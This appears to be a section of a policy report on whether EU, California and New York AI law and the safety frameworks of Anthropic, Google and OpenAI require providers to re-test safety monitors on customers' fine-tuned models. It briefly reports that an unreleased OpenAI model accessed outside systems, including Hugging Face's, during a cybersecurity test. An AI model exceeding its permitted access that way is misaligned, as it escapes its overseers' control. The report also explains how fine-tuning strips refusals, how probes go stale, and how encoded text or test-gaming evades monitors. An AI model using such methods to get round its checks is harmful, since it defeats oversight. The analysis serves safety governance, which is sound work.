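Re-testing a monitor on a customer's model can cost as little as a few tens of dollars, but none of the main laws on advanced AI in the European Union, California and New York expressly requires it. All three use the number of computing operations used to train a model to help decide who has which duties. A typical fine-tuning job adds so few operations that the customer almost never becomes legally responsible for the model. It is less clear how far the original provider's duties extend to the customer's version.

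### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which include large language models. Their providers must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. None of these duties involves testing safeguards.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models, whose failures or misuse could do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These rules don't require the provider of a model below that threshold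 to check its safeguards, even on the source model, unless the Commission designates the model individually.

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on August 24, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026).

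Providers of models released before the duties began in August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. This includes GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Microsoft plans to run its fine-tunes of both until October 2027, about two months after that deadline. GPT-5 came out a few days after the duties began, so it has no grace period.

### The one-third criterion

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the EU AI Act doesn't settle who is responsible for a model after someone else fine-tunes it. The European Commission addressed this in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). A company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indicator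 of such a change.

Customers often can't know or estimate the original figure. When they can't, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

The guidelines include a standard approximation for the operations needed to train a large language model:

C ≈ 6PD

where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens processed in training. Suppose a customer fine-tunes a model with 100 billion weights on 10 million tokens. The job takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷, or 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is too few by a factor of more than half a million. The table shows how little this depends on the size of the file.

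| Fine-tuning job on a model with 100 billion weights | Operations | How many times too small |
|---|---|---|
| Ten examples of 500 tokens | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 billion |
| 10 million tokens | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 560,000 |
| 10 million tokens, ten passes | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 56,000 |
| 1 billion tokens | 6 × 10²⁰ | 5,600 |

A customer that ran the 10-million-token job every day for a century would still fall short by a factor of 15, even if the jobs counted together. LoRA widens the gap slightly because it doesn't calculate updates for the frozen weights.

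If the customer does know the original figure, the size of the model drops out of the comparison, since P is the same on both sides. The modification exceeds a third of the original operations when

6PD > ⅓ × 6PD₀, or D > D₀/3

where D₀ is the number of tokens in the original training. In other words, the customer would have to train on a third as much text as the developer did. For a model with 100 billion weights and 10²⁵ operations, that is about 5.6 trillion tokens. The 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used for its distilled models, the heaviest training in any of the probe studies described earlier, would have to average 7 million tokens each to reach it.

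The European Commission accepts that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking. Reinforcement fine-tuning could narrow the gap, because the model writes many answers for each task and the guidelines count operations spent on generating private training data for systemic-risk models. But the gap is several orders of magnitude, so a fine-tune could use much more compute and still not meet the criterion.

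The threshold is only an indicator, so under the guidelines a much smaller job could still make a significant difference to systemic risk, for instance by removing a model's refusals. The European Commission's FAQ, however, says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than one-third of the original compute. A customer reading both could reasonably conclude that an ordinary fine-tuning job will not make it a provider.

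A customer that crossed the threshold would have to document only its own modification and the data used for it. But if the original model had systemic risk, the customer would also take on the full duties to assess and reduce that risk.

### Who is responsible for the customer's version

The customer's exemption doesn't automatically make the original provider responsible for the fine-tuned model. Under the guidelines, any further development by the original provider, or on its behalf, is part of the same model's lifecycle, but different rules apply when another company makes the change. With a fine-tuning API, the customer orders the job and the provider carries it out, so either could count as the modifier.

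The European Commission leaves the question of who counts as the modifier to case-by-case assessment. In a footnote, it says that control over the weights may be an important factor, and gives fine-tuning through an API as an example. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has since published answers to companies' questions, which also link responsibility to the level of modification and to operational control. On this approach, when a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's API, the provider is probably the modifier and the fine-tune is another version of the source model. If the source model has systemic risk, the provider's continuing duty to assess and reduce that risk also covers the fine-tune.

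If the customer counts as the modifier instead, the guidelines don't expressly assign responsibility for the fine-tuned model to anyone. Orrick reads them as implicitly leaving the duties with the original provider, except perhaps where a customer markets the model under its own name. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* treats a company that does modest fine-tuning as the provider of an AI system, a separate role with its own obligations, and leaves the duties for the model with the original provider.

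The Commission's reasoning supports this reading. It shifts responsibility above the threshold partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. That implies the provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications and should allow for them. It's doubtful that the provider can foresee those effects, since Fraser and colleagues found that even fine-tuning jobs differing only in random seed can affect safety differently. But a provider can at least foresee that fine-tuning may weaken safeguards.

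Responsibility is harder to assign when a third company does the fine-tuning. When Microsoft fine-tunes an OpenAI model for a customer, Microsoft runs the training and hosts the result. Microsoft may be the modifier if that depends on who controls the weights, but the job is still too small to make either Microsoft or the customer the provider. OpenAI would then keep the provider's duties for a version it neither trained nor hosts. The companies can share the work by contract, but the guidelines don't cover how to divide it.

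The best reading is that the customer has no provider duties for the model, and that the original provider's duties cover the customer's version if the source model has systemic risk, most clearly when that provider also hosts the fine-tune. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the question.

### Re-assessment under the Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, sets out in more detail what providers of systemic-risk models should do when a model changes. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show this another way and may get more requests for information.

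The chapter's definition of a model includes versions fine-tuned for different purposes and doesn't distinguish between the provider's fine-tunes and a customer's. When signatories assess systemic risk, they must consider all the versions that together create it. These include the most advanced versions, their counterparts with few or no safeguards, and the versions in wide use. A customer's fine-tune of a leading model could be one of those counterparts if it has lost its refusals and its monitor is stale.

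Signatories to the code carry out light evaluations throughout a model's life at trigger points that they choose and justify, such as a certain amount of time or training compute. A provider could make the end of every fine-tuning job a trigger point, though the code doesn't require it. The release checks at OpenAI and Microsoft already resemble these light evaluations.

A provider must do a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market, and again when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. The chapter's examples include further training that materially changes the model's capabilities or tendencies. A provider that deliberately makes such a change must finish the new assessment before releasing the result. Signatories must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

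Read strictly, this could require a full assessment before the release of any fine-tune that materially weakens a systemic-risk model's safeguards. But it doesn't require one for every fine-tuning job. A provider could assess its fine-tuning service as a whole, show that the risk remains acceptable across the range of models customers produce, and reassess only when a job falls outside that range. For an activation monitor, this assessment would need results from a sample of customers' models as well as from the source model.

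The code also has a lighter procedure for a "similarly safe or safer" model, which can skip outside evaluation. To qualify, a model must score no higher than an already assessed one on benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible differences. Many customers' fine-tunes would easily meet that condition, including some that had lost their refusals, because training that removes refusals need not make a model more capable. There must also be no known difference in safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. A provider that had never tested its monitor on the fine-tune would find it hard to defend a claim that it knew of no such difference, because Duan's benchmark and the other probe studies make one foreseeable, and the code requires a wide safety margin where information is missing.

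The code's example safeguards include monitoring and filtering a model's inputs or outputs, but not monitoring its activations, which the code mentions only as something evaluators may need access to. It requires safeguards to withstand attacks, and gives fine-tuning attacks as one of two examples. The more a signatory's case for accepting the risk depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the signatory must test it. A company that relies on a probe to justify releasing a model therefore has to test the probe, and if it also sells fine-tuning of that model, a test that ignores fine-tuning would be hard to call adequate. This is the closest any of these legal texts comes to requiring revalidation.

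### Substantially modified models in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that this total includes both the initial training and later fine-tuning or other modifications. The threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, so outsiders can't verify whether these models exceed California's threshold.

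New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating in the state. The version the governor signed in December 2025 also covered some models distilled from a frontier model, even if their own training fell below the threshold. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that a March 2026 amendment removed that provision and a test based on training cost. A small model trained on a frontier model's answers is now covered only if its own training exceeds the threshold.

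The two states' method of counting compute has a different effect from the EU criterion. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* gives New York's wording, which counts the original training run and any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* confirms that California calculates its total the same way. If the source model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, adding 6 × 10¹⁸ for a fine-tune leaves the total far above the threshold, so the customer's version remains a frontier model however small the fine-tune is.

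This doesn't make the customer a frontier developer. A job of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations is about 17 million times too small, so the customer could qualify only if the original developer's operations counted as its own. That reading is unlikely under California's definition, which refers to computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use.

The legal duties fall on the provider and depend partly on its revenue. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. Among other subjects, the framework must cover how the company reduces such risks, judges whether its safeguards are adequate before deploying a model, and uses outside assessors (Mayer Brown, 2025). Catastrophic risks include help with weapons of mass destruction and incidents that kill or seriously injure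 more than 50 people, but not everyday failures such as hate speech.

All frontier developers must also publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). A large developer must summarise its catastrophic risk assessments in the report. The amended New York law follows California's closely and appears to use the same trigger.

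Neither law appears to define "substantially modified". A customer's private fine-tune of a frontier model is a modified version, and the provider makes it available to the customer. The modification is trivial in the computing it uses but could be substantial in its effect, for example if a model that used to refuse requests about biological weapons now answers them. An ordinary fine-tuning job through an API probably doesn't trigger a report, because otherwise a provider with thousands of customers would have to publish thousands of reports about private models. A provider would have a much weaker argument for not publishing one if it knew that a fine-tune had lost its protection against catastrophic misuse.

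Neither state requires activation monitors or specifies how a developer must test them. But California requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so a large developer must revalidate monitors on customers' models if its framework promises this. A framework that describes monitoring only on the developer's own models doesn't create that obligation.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

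The Commission defends its thresholds mainly as simple and fair to small companies. A developer can estimate where it stands from little more than the number of weights and training tokens. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack (*Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*) that many European businesses modify existing models instead of building their own, and that small modifications should not burden them unduly.

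The Code of Practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations of systemic risk, while the average fine-tune in Egler and colleagues' study cost $120. Requiring every customer to carry out such an evaluation would end most legitimate fine-tuning, and would bring little benefit if the provider is better placed to run the tests.

The Commission also defends making the threshold relative to the original model. Training a model with ten times as many weights on the same text takes about ten times as many operations, so a fixed threshold would affect customers of large models first. Under a relative threshold, the same text is treated much the same whatever the model's size.

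Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) warn in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that companies that modify a model can make it more capable or damage its safety features, and that this can make rules on the original developer ineffective. Lawyers writing for Technology's Legal Edge report that fine-tuning on modest datasets has quickly had a material effect on models' capabilities. The first row of the table above illustrates the objection about safety. Ten harmful examples were enough to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals in 2023, yet a job of that size on the example model would fall short of the EU threshold by a factor of about a billion.

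The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter criticise a different threshold, 10²⁵ operations of training compute, because it may cover too many models. They assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, and they warn that hundreds of models may pass the threshold within a few years. They want the European Commission to consider thresholds based on what models can do. The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy and says it may use other criteria in future.

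The critics are right about safeguards, because the number of operations used in a fine-tune is almost no guide to whether it has removed a refusal or made a probe stale. Either can take very little compute. Shire and Kim's 25-step fine-tunes, for example, had very different effects on false alarms depending on the dataset. Compute is a reasonable, if rough, guide to how much capability a developer has built into a model, because building capability takes a lot of it.

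That doesn't mean lawmakers should regulate every customer. Williams and colleagues recognise that this would be hard with so many downstream developers, and expect that lawmakers will need to require the original developer to reduce the risks of modification. Such rules suit fine-tuning APIs well because the provider has the weights, runs the monitor and can test both before release. A law could keep the compute threshold for deciding when a customer becomes a provider, but require the company that hosts the model to check its safeguards after any change to the weights. This would place little burden on the customer and would cover even the fine-tuning job that used ten examples.

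Such a rule wouldn't apply to a customer who downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it privately. The original developer can test in advance how easily fine-tuning removes the model's safeguards, but it can't check the fine-tuned model and has no monitor running on it to revalidate.

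## Company commitments and how they could cover customers' models

The law leaves most of the detail to developers, so whether anyone tests a monitor on a customer's fine-tuned model depends largely on what the provider has promised. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each publish a framework for preventing the most severe harms from their models, such as help with biological weapons. Anthropic and Google don't mention customers' fine-tunes in theirs. Under OpenAI's framework, launching a fine-tuning service may prompt a new safety assessment, but the rules on scope don't require testing each customer's model.

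### Anthropic's promise on classifiers

In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its protections against its models helping with known chemical and biological weapons, including "classifier guards at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". This sets a minimum strength for the classifiers but doesn't specify whether they must meet it on a customer's version of Claude.

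Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its "publicly deployed models", the safeguards on each and how well they work. The policy doesn't define "publicly deployed". The term plausibly covers a fine-tune behind a bank's public chatbot, but less plausibly one that only the bank's analysts can use. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together if it can justify the grouping, so one analysis could cover thousands of fine-tunes. To justify that, Anthropic would need evidence that the safeguards work about equally well on all of them, which it could get by re-testing a random sample.

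Between Risk Reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. A fine-tune that has only lost its refusals wouldn't trigger one. Anthropic also commits to keep its practices in line with the safeguards a Risk Report describes, or to report noteworthy changes. This commitment is more useful for customers' models, because if a Risk Report described a probe as running on every version of Claude, Anthropic would have to keep it running on fine-tunes or disclose that it had stopped.

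### Google's definition of a model

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a model more broadly: two versions count as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from "the same foundational training run". A customer's fine-tune of Gemini easily fits this definition, so the safeguards Google requires for a dangerous model would seem to apply to the fine-tune too.

The rules on testing are narrower. Google repeats its full assessment of a later version only if the version has gained meaningful capabilities or performance and Google believes the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. To check for such gains, it compares versions after further training, using general benchmarks among other evidence. A fine-tuned model that no longer refuses requests and has an outdated monitor could score the same as its source model and need no further test.

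Google can also skip the full assessment for "low-risk external deployments", which it defines as small private releases to particular groups or organisations. Its example is a release to a few trusted testers, but many customers' fine-tunes fit the definition. Google warns that releasing weights, or letting someone modify them without authorisation, may allow safeguards to be removed. A customer's authorised fine-tune can also remove refusals, but the framework has no matching provision for it.

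### OpenAI's trigger for new assessments

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology, for example, if it could give novices meaningful help creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before releasing the model.

The framework also applies when a significant change in how OpenAI offers a model makes an earlier safety report "no longer reasonably applicable". OpenAI's examples include "enabling finetuning" and releasing weights. OpenAI would therefore normally do one assessment when it opens a fine-tuning service, however many customers later submit files. According to a footnote, fine-tunes of a model below High ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe their capabilities have risen significantly.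 The footnote doesn't cover fine-tunes of a model at High or above, where a failed monitor would matter most.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised version 2 for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (Fortune, 2025). He welcomed the update overall but wrote that "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments." Assessing the fine-tuning service once doesn't fully answer his criticism, because jobs on the same service can affect refusals and monitors very differently.

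OpenAI chooses how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and sets a threshold the safeguard must meet. That is the right structure for a monitoring guarantee. But OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards in new deployments with little further stress-testing. This is reasonable for a text classifier, but Duan's benchmark is a strong reason to retest a frozen probe.

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* matters more legally because OpenAI uses it to comply with California's law and the EU's code of practice. Under the framework, OpenAI updates its report on a model covered by the EU's law if, for example, the model's capabilities "materially change through further post-training" or its use materially increases risk. OpenAI may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model. The framework doesn't mention customers' fine-tunes, so it contains no explicit promise about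 them for a regulator to enforce.

### OpenAI's monitoring since August 2026

OpenAI began revising its rules after one of its unreleased models accessed outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test. In August 2026 it was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

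OpenAI has also expanded its use of activation monitors. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security) describes classifiers that read activations at every token a model generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI was already monitoring its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, in which the weights keep changing. If it uses activation classifiers there, it must already deal with monitors that become stale as the weights change, and it could use the same methods for customers' fine-tuned models.

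On November 18, OpenAI published a fuller account, *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company now monitors most internal and external uses of its models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Those uses could include fine-tunes, but a customer can't infer that OpenAI monitors a particular fine-tune or has tested a monitor on it.

### What a commitment has to specify

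A provider could truthfully promise to "monitor fine-tuned models for misuse" while running a stale probe on all of them. The table gives an example of a more precise commitment. None of the three companies has published one like it.

| Question | Possible commitment | Gap it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Every model that we or a partner host and whose weights derive from ours, however many fine-tunes lie between | A fine-tune of a fine-tune, or one on a partner's cloud, has no clear owner |
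| What triggers a re-test? | Any change to the weights, the monitor, its threshold or the numerical precision | A test triggered by new capabilities misses a stale monitor |
| What must the monitor achieve? | At least 95% recall and at most 0.1% false positives at the threshold in service, for each named kind of harm and traffic, at 95% confidence | A good AUC can hide poor recall |
| What happens if it fails? | A text classifier checks all traffic until we repair the monitor and it passes on fresh cases | An honest customer loses its model, or the provider releases it unprotected |
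| What do we disclose? | To the customer, its own results; to the public, how many fine-tunes we tested, how many failed and what we did | Nobody outside can tell whether the provider kept its promise |

The provider should keep the exact test prompts and thresholds private, because a hostile customer could train a model to pass the tests. Anthropic offers a useful precedent for this kind of secrecy: it discloses where it has removed material from a Risk Report, and about once a year it pays an outside party to check whether it followed its main procedures. A similar reviewer could inspect the test records without publishing them.

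### Re-testing every fine-tune

This is Duan's recommendation for probes, and OpenAI and Microsoft could build it into their release checks.

The cost of testing is modest for most fine-tuning jobs but not for the cheapest. The smallest useful test costs about $29, at least 145 times as much as the ten-example job that removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals for less than $0.20. But exempting cheap jobs would leave attacks like this one untested. A provider could charge a fixed fee for each finished model or include the test in the price of running the model.

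Chance failures are a bigger problem. Suppose a provider has 10,000 fine-tunes, and the monitor misses only 1% of harmful cases on each. If each monitor is tested on 59 harmful cases and no misses are allowed, nearly 4,500 would fail. With 181 cases and four misses allowed, nearly 400 still would. A provider that blocked every fine-tune that failed would turn away hundreds of customers whose monitors work well, so a failure should lead to a larger test and, if necessary, a repair.

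This policy protects privacy comparatively well because the provider can run its own stored prompts through the customer's model without reading the customer's documents. Testing on the customer's real traffic is more informative but more intrusive. The provider would still need other defences against deliberate evasion.

### Re-testing by risk tier

All three companies already match safeguards to a model's capabilities. A provider could apply the same principle to re-testing by fully testing every fine-tune of its most dangerous models and only a random sample of other fine-tunes. It would also run a quick check for false alarms on every fine-tune.

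Critics could object to tiers because nobody can yet predict which fine-tuning jobs will damage a monitor, and the results from Duan and from Shire and Kim support this. The objection is a good one if tiers are based on how harmless a training file looks, but weaker if they are based on how much harm a missed request could do, since a stale weapons monitor is less dangerous on a model that knows little about weapons.

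Suppose 500 of the 10,000 fine-tunes come from the most dangerous models. The provider tests all 500, plus a random 300 of the other 9,500. At $29 each, the 800 tests cost $23,200, compared with $290,000 for testing everything. The provider then retests any of the 300 that failed. If none of the 300 turns out to have a stale monitor, the provider can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the 9,500 do, which could still be as many as 95 models. The provider could honestly publish a guarantee about the 9,500 as a group, but it couldn't promise each of those customers that their own monitor works.

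### Text classifiers for the whole service

A provider could instead promise one set of safeguards for every model it hosts and use text classifiers to provide them, so it wouldn't need to test probes separately for each customer. Anthropic's commitment to maintain its classifier guards and OpenAI's risk checks on requests come closest to this policy, though neither company has presented its approach as a way to cover fine-tuned models.

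Anthropic's figures imply that running a strong text classifier on every exchange added about 36% to computing costs, compared with about 1% for its later system, which runs a probe first. The difference is 35 cents per dollar of model use. If prices follow computing costs, a $29 re-test that lets the provider keep the probe pays for itself after about $83 of use. This break-even point is only a rough estimate because the figures come from different companies and years, but a busy customer would pass it quickly.

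Encoded text remains the most serious technical weakness. A provider could pause any exchange that its classifier can't read, but honest customers with unusual data formats would need a way to get an exemption.

The policy also means that software reads all of a customer's traffic, and a false alarm can have lasting effects. For its own models, OpenAI may first delay an answer while it runs more checks. If it is confident that a user has broken its rules, it can block that user's "safety identifier", an ID that the customer's application sends with each request. The customer's other users are unaffected, but OpenAI can't currently unblock an identifier. A commitment covering specialised fine-tunes should therefore include an appeal that can reverse a mistake, with a deadline for the decision.

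### Withholding fine-tuning from the most capable models

A provider could also refuse to fine-tune its most capable models until it has shown that their safeguards survive fine-tuning. None of the three frameworks requires this. OpenAI's wind-down has a similar effect, though the company attributes it to falling demand.

Withholding models from fine-tuning also prevents legitimate uses. OpenAI's argument that newer models need less fine-tuning is plausible for tone and format, but less so for a specialised skill that the model lacks. Some customers would switch to open-weight models on their own servers, where no provider monitors them. The added risk depends on how close those models are in capability to the ones withheld.

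Withholding fine-tuning makes most sense as a temporary measure with a published condition for ending it. For example, the provider could run 59 varied fine-tuning jobs of its own on a new model and open the service if the monitor met its target on all of them. Customers would then know what they were waiting for, and the provider would have a reason to do the work.

### The policies applied to five jobs

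The policies work better together than alone. A sensible default is to re-test by tier, use a text classifier on all traffic wherever a monitor has failed or is untested, and withhold fine-tuning only where neither safeguard is good enough. Five hypothetical jobs show where each policy needs adjusting.

| Job | Re-test every fine-tune | Re-test by tier | Text classifiers | Withhold the top models |
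|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm's document style | Works | Works, with occasional full tests | Works, but reads client documents | Little lost |
| Tool that rewrites personal data | Works if the test includes privacy monitors | Fails if tiers reflect only catastrophic risk | Flags normal requests | Little lost |
| Approved security firm's model | Works with a limited exemption | Full test | Flags normal requests | Prevents a valuable use |
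| Fine-tune of a fine-tune | Works with a fixed standard | Works if the tier carries over | Works on readable text | Works if the ban carries over |
| Weights on the customer's servers | Lapses after the next change | Needs a separate assessment | Provider can't enforce it | Prevents export of top fine-tunes |

**The law firm** wants contracts and letters in its house style. The main risks are that fine-tuning accidentally weakens refusals or makes the monitor flag ordinary documents. Stored prompts can reveal both problems without exposing a client's file. If the monitor fails, the fallback classifier would have to process confidential letters, so the firm might prefer to wait a day for a repair. The provider should offer that choice. If the firm needs only a style, a prompt with a few sample letters may be enough without fine-tuning.

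**The tool that rewrites personal data** replaces names and addresses in documents before a company shares them. Personal-data probes were the most fragile in Duan's benchmark, but the company frameworks focus on severe harms, so this tool wouldn't be a priority under them. The provider should check whether personal data remains in the output, and measure recall on documents where the tool has missed some. An alarm on the input would be useless even if it were accurate, because nearly every request legitimately contains personal data.

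**The approved security firm** wants a model that finds weaknesses in its clients' software. Anthropic allows trusted users exemptions from its classifier guards, and OpenAI accepts trust in users as one possible argument that a deployment is safe. An exemption should cover only the monitor that obstructs the approved work. The monitor for biological weapons should stay on, since the firm doesn't need help with them, and the provider has to re-test it because training on code can shift its scores too. For cyber requests, the provider could log alarms instead of blocking the requests, and review any alarms that involve systems outside the firm's contracts. Of the five jobs, this is the most likely to trigger a new assessment under the existing frameworks, because training could make the model substantially better at a dangerous task.

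The provider should test **a fine-tune of a fine-tune** against the original promise rather than against its parent. If each version may lose two percentage points of recall compared with its parent, recall could fall from 95% to 85% after five rounds even though every version passed. The provider should also record each version's ancestors, so that if it finds hidden misbehaviour in one version, it can re-test every model built on that version. Google's definition of a model suits this case well, because the number of rounds doesn't matter as long as the basic capabilities come from the same original training.

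Once a provider gives a customer **exported weights**, it no longer controls the model. The customer can switch off the monitor, change its threshold or retrain the model. A contract could require the customer to run the monitor and report test results, but the provider couldn't easily verify the reports. OpenAI lists both releasing weights and enabling fine-tuning as reasons for a new assessment, and gives fine-tuning as an example of how to test a model before releasing its weights. That is the right approach even for a single customer, because the provider has to judge what the model could do with its safeguards removed. The provider's monitoring guarantee should end at export, and the contract should state this.
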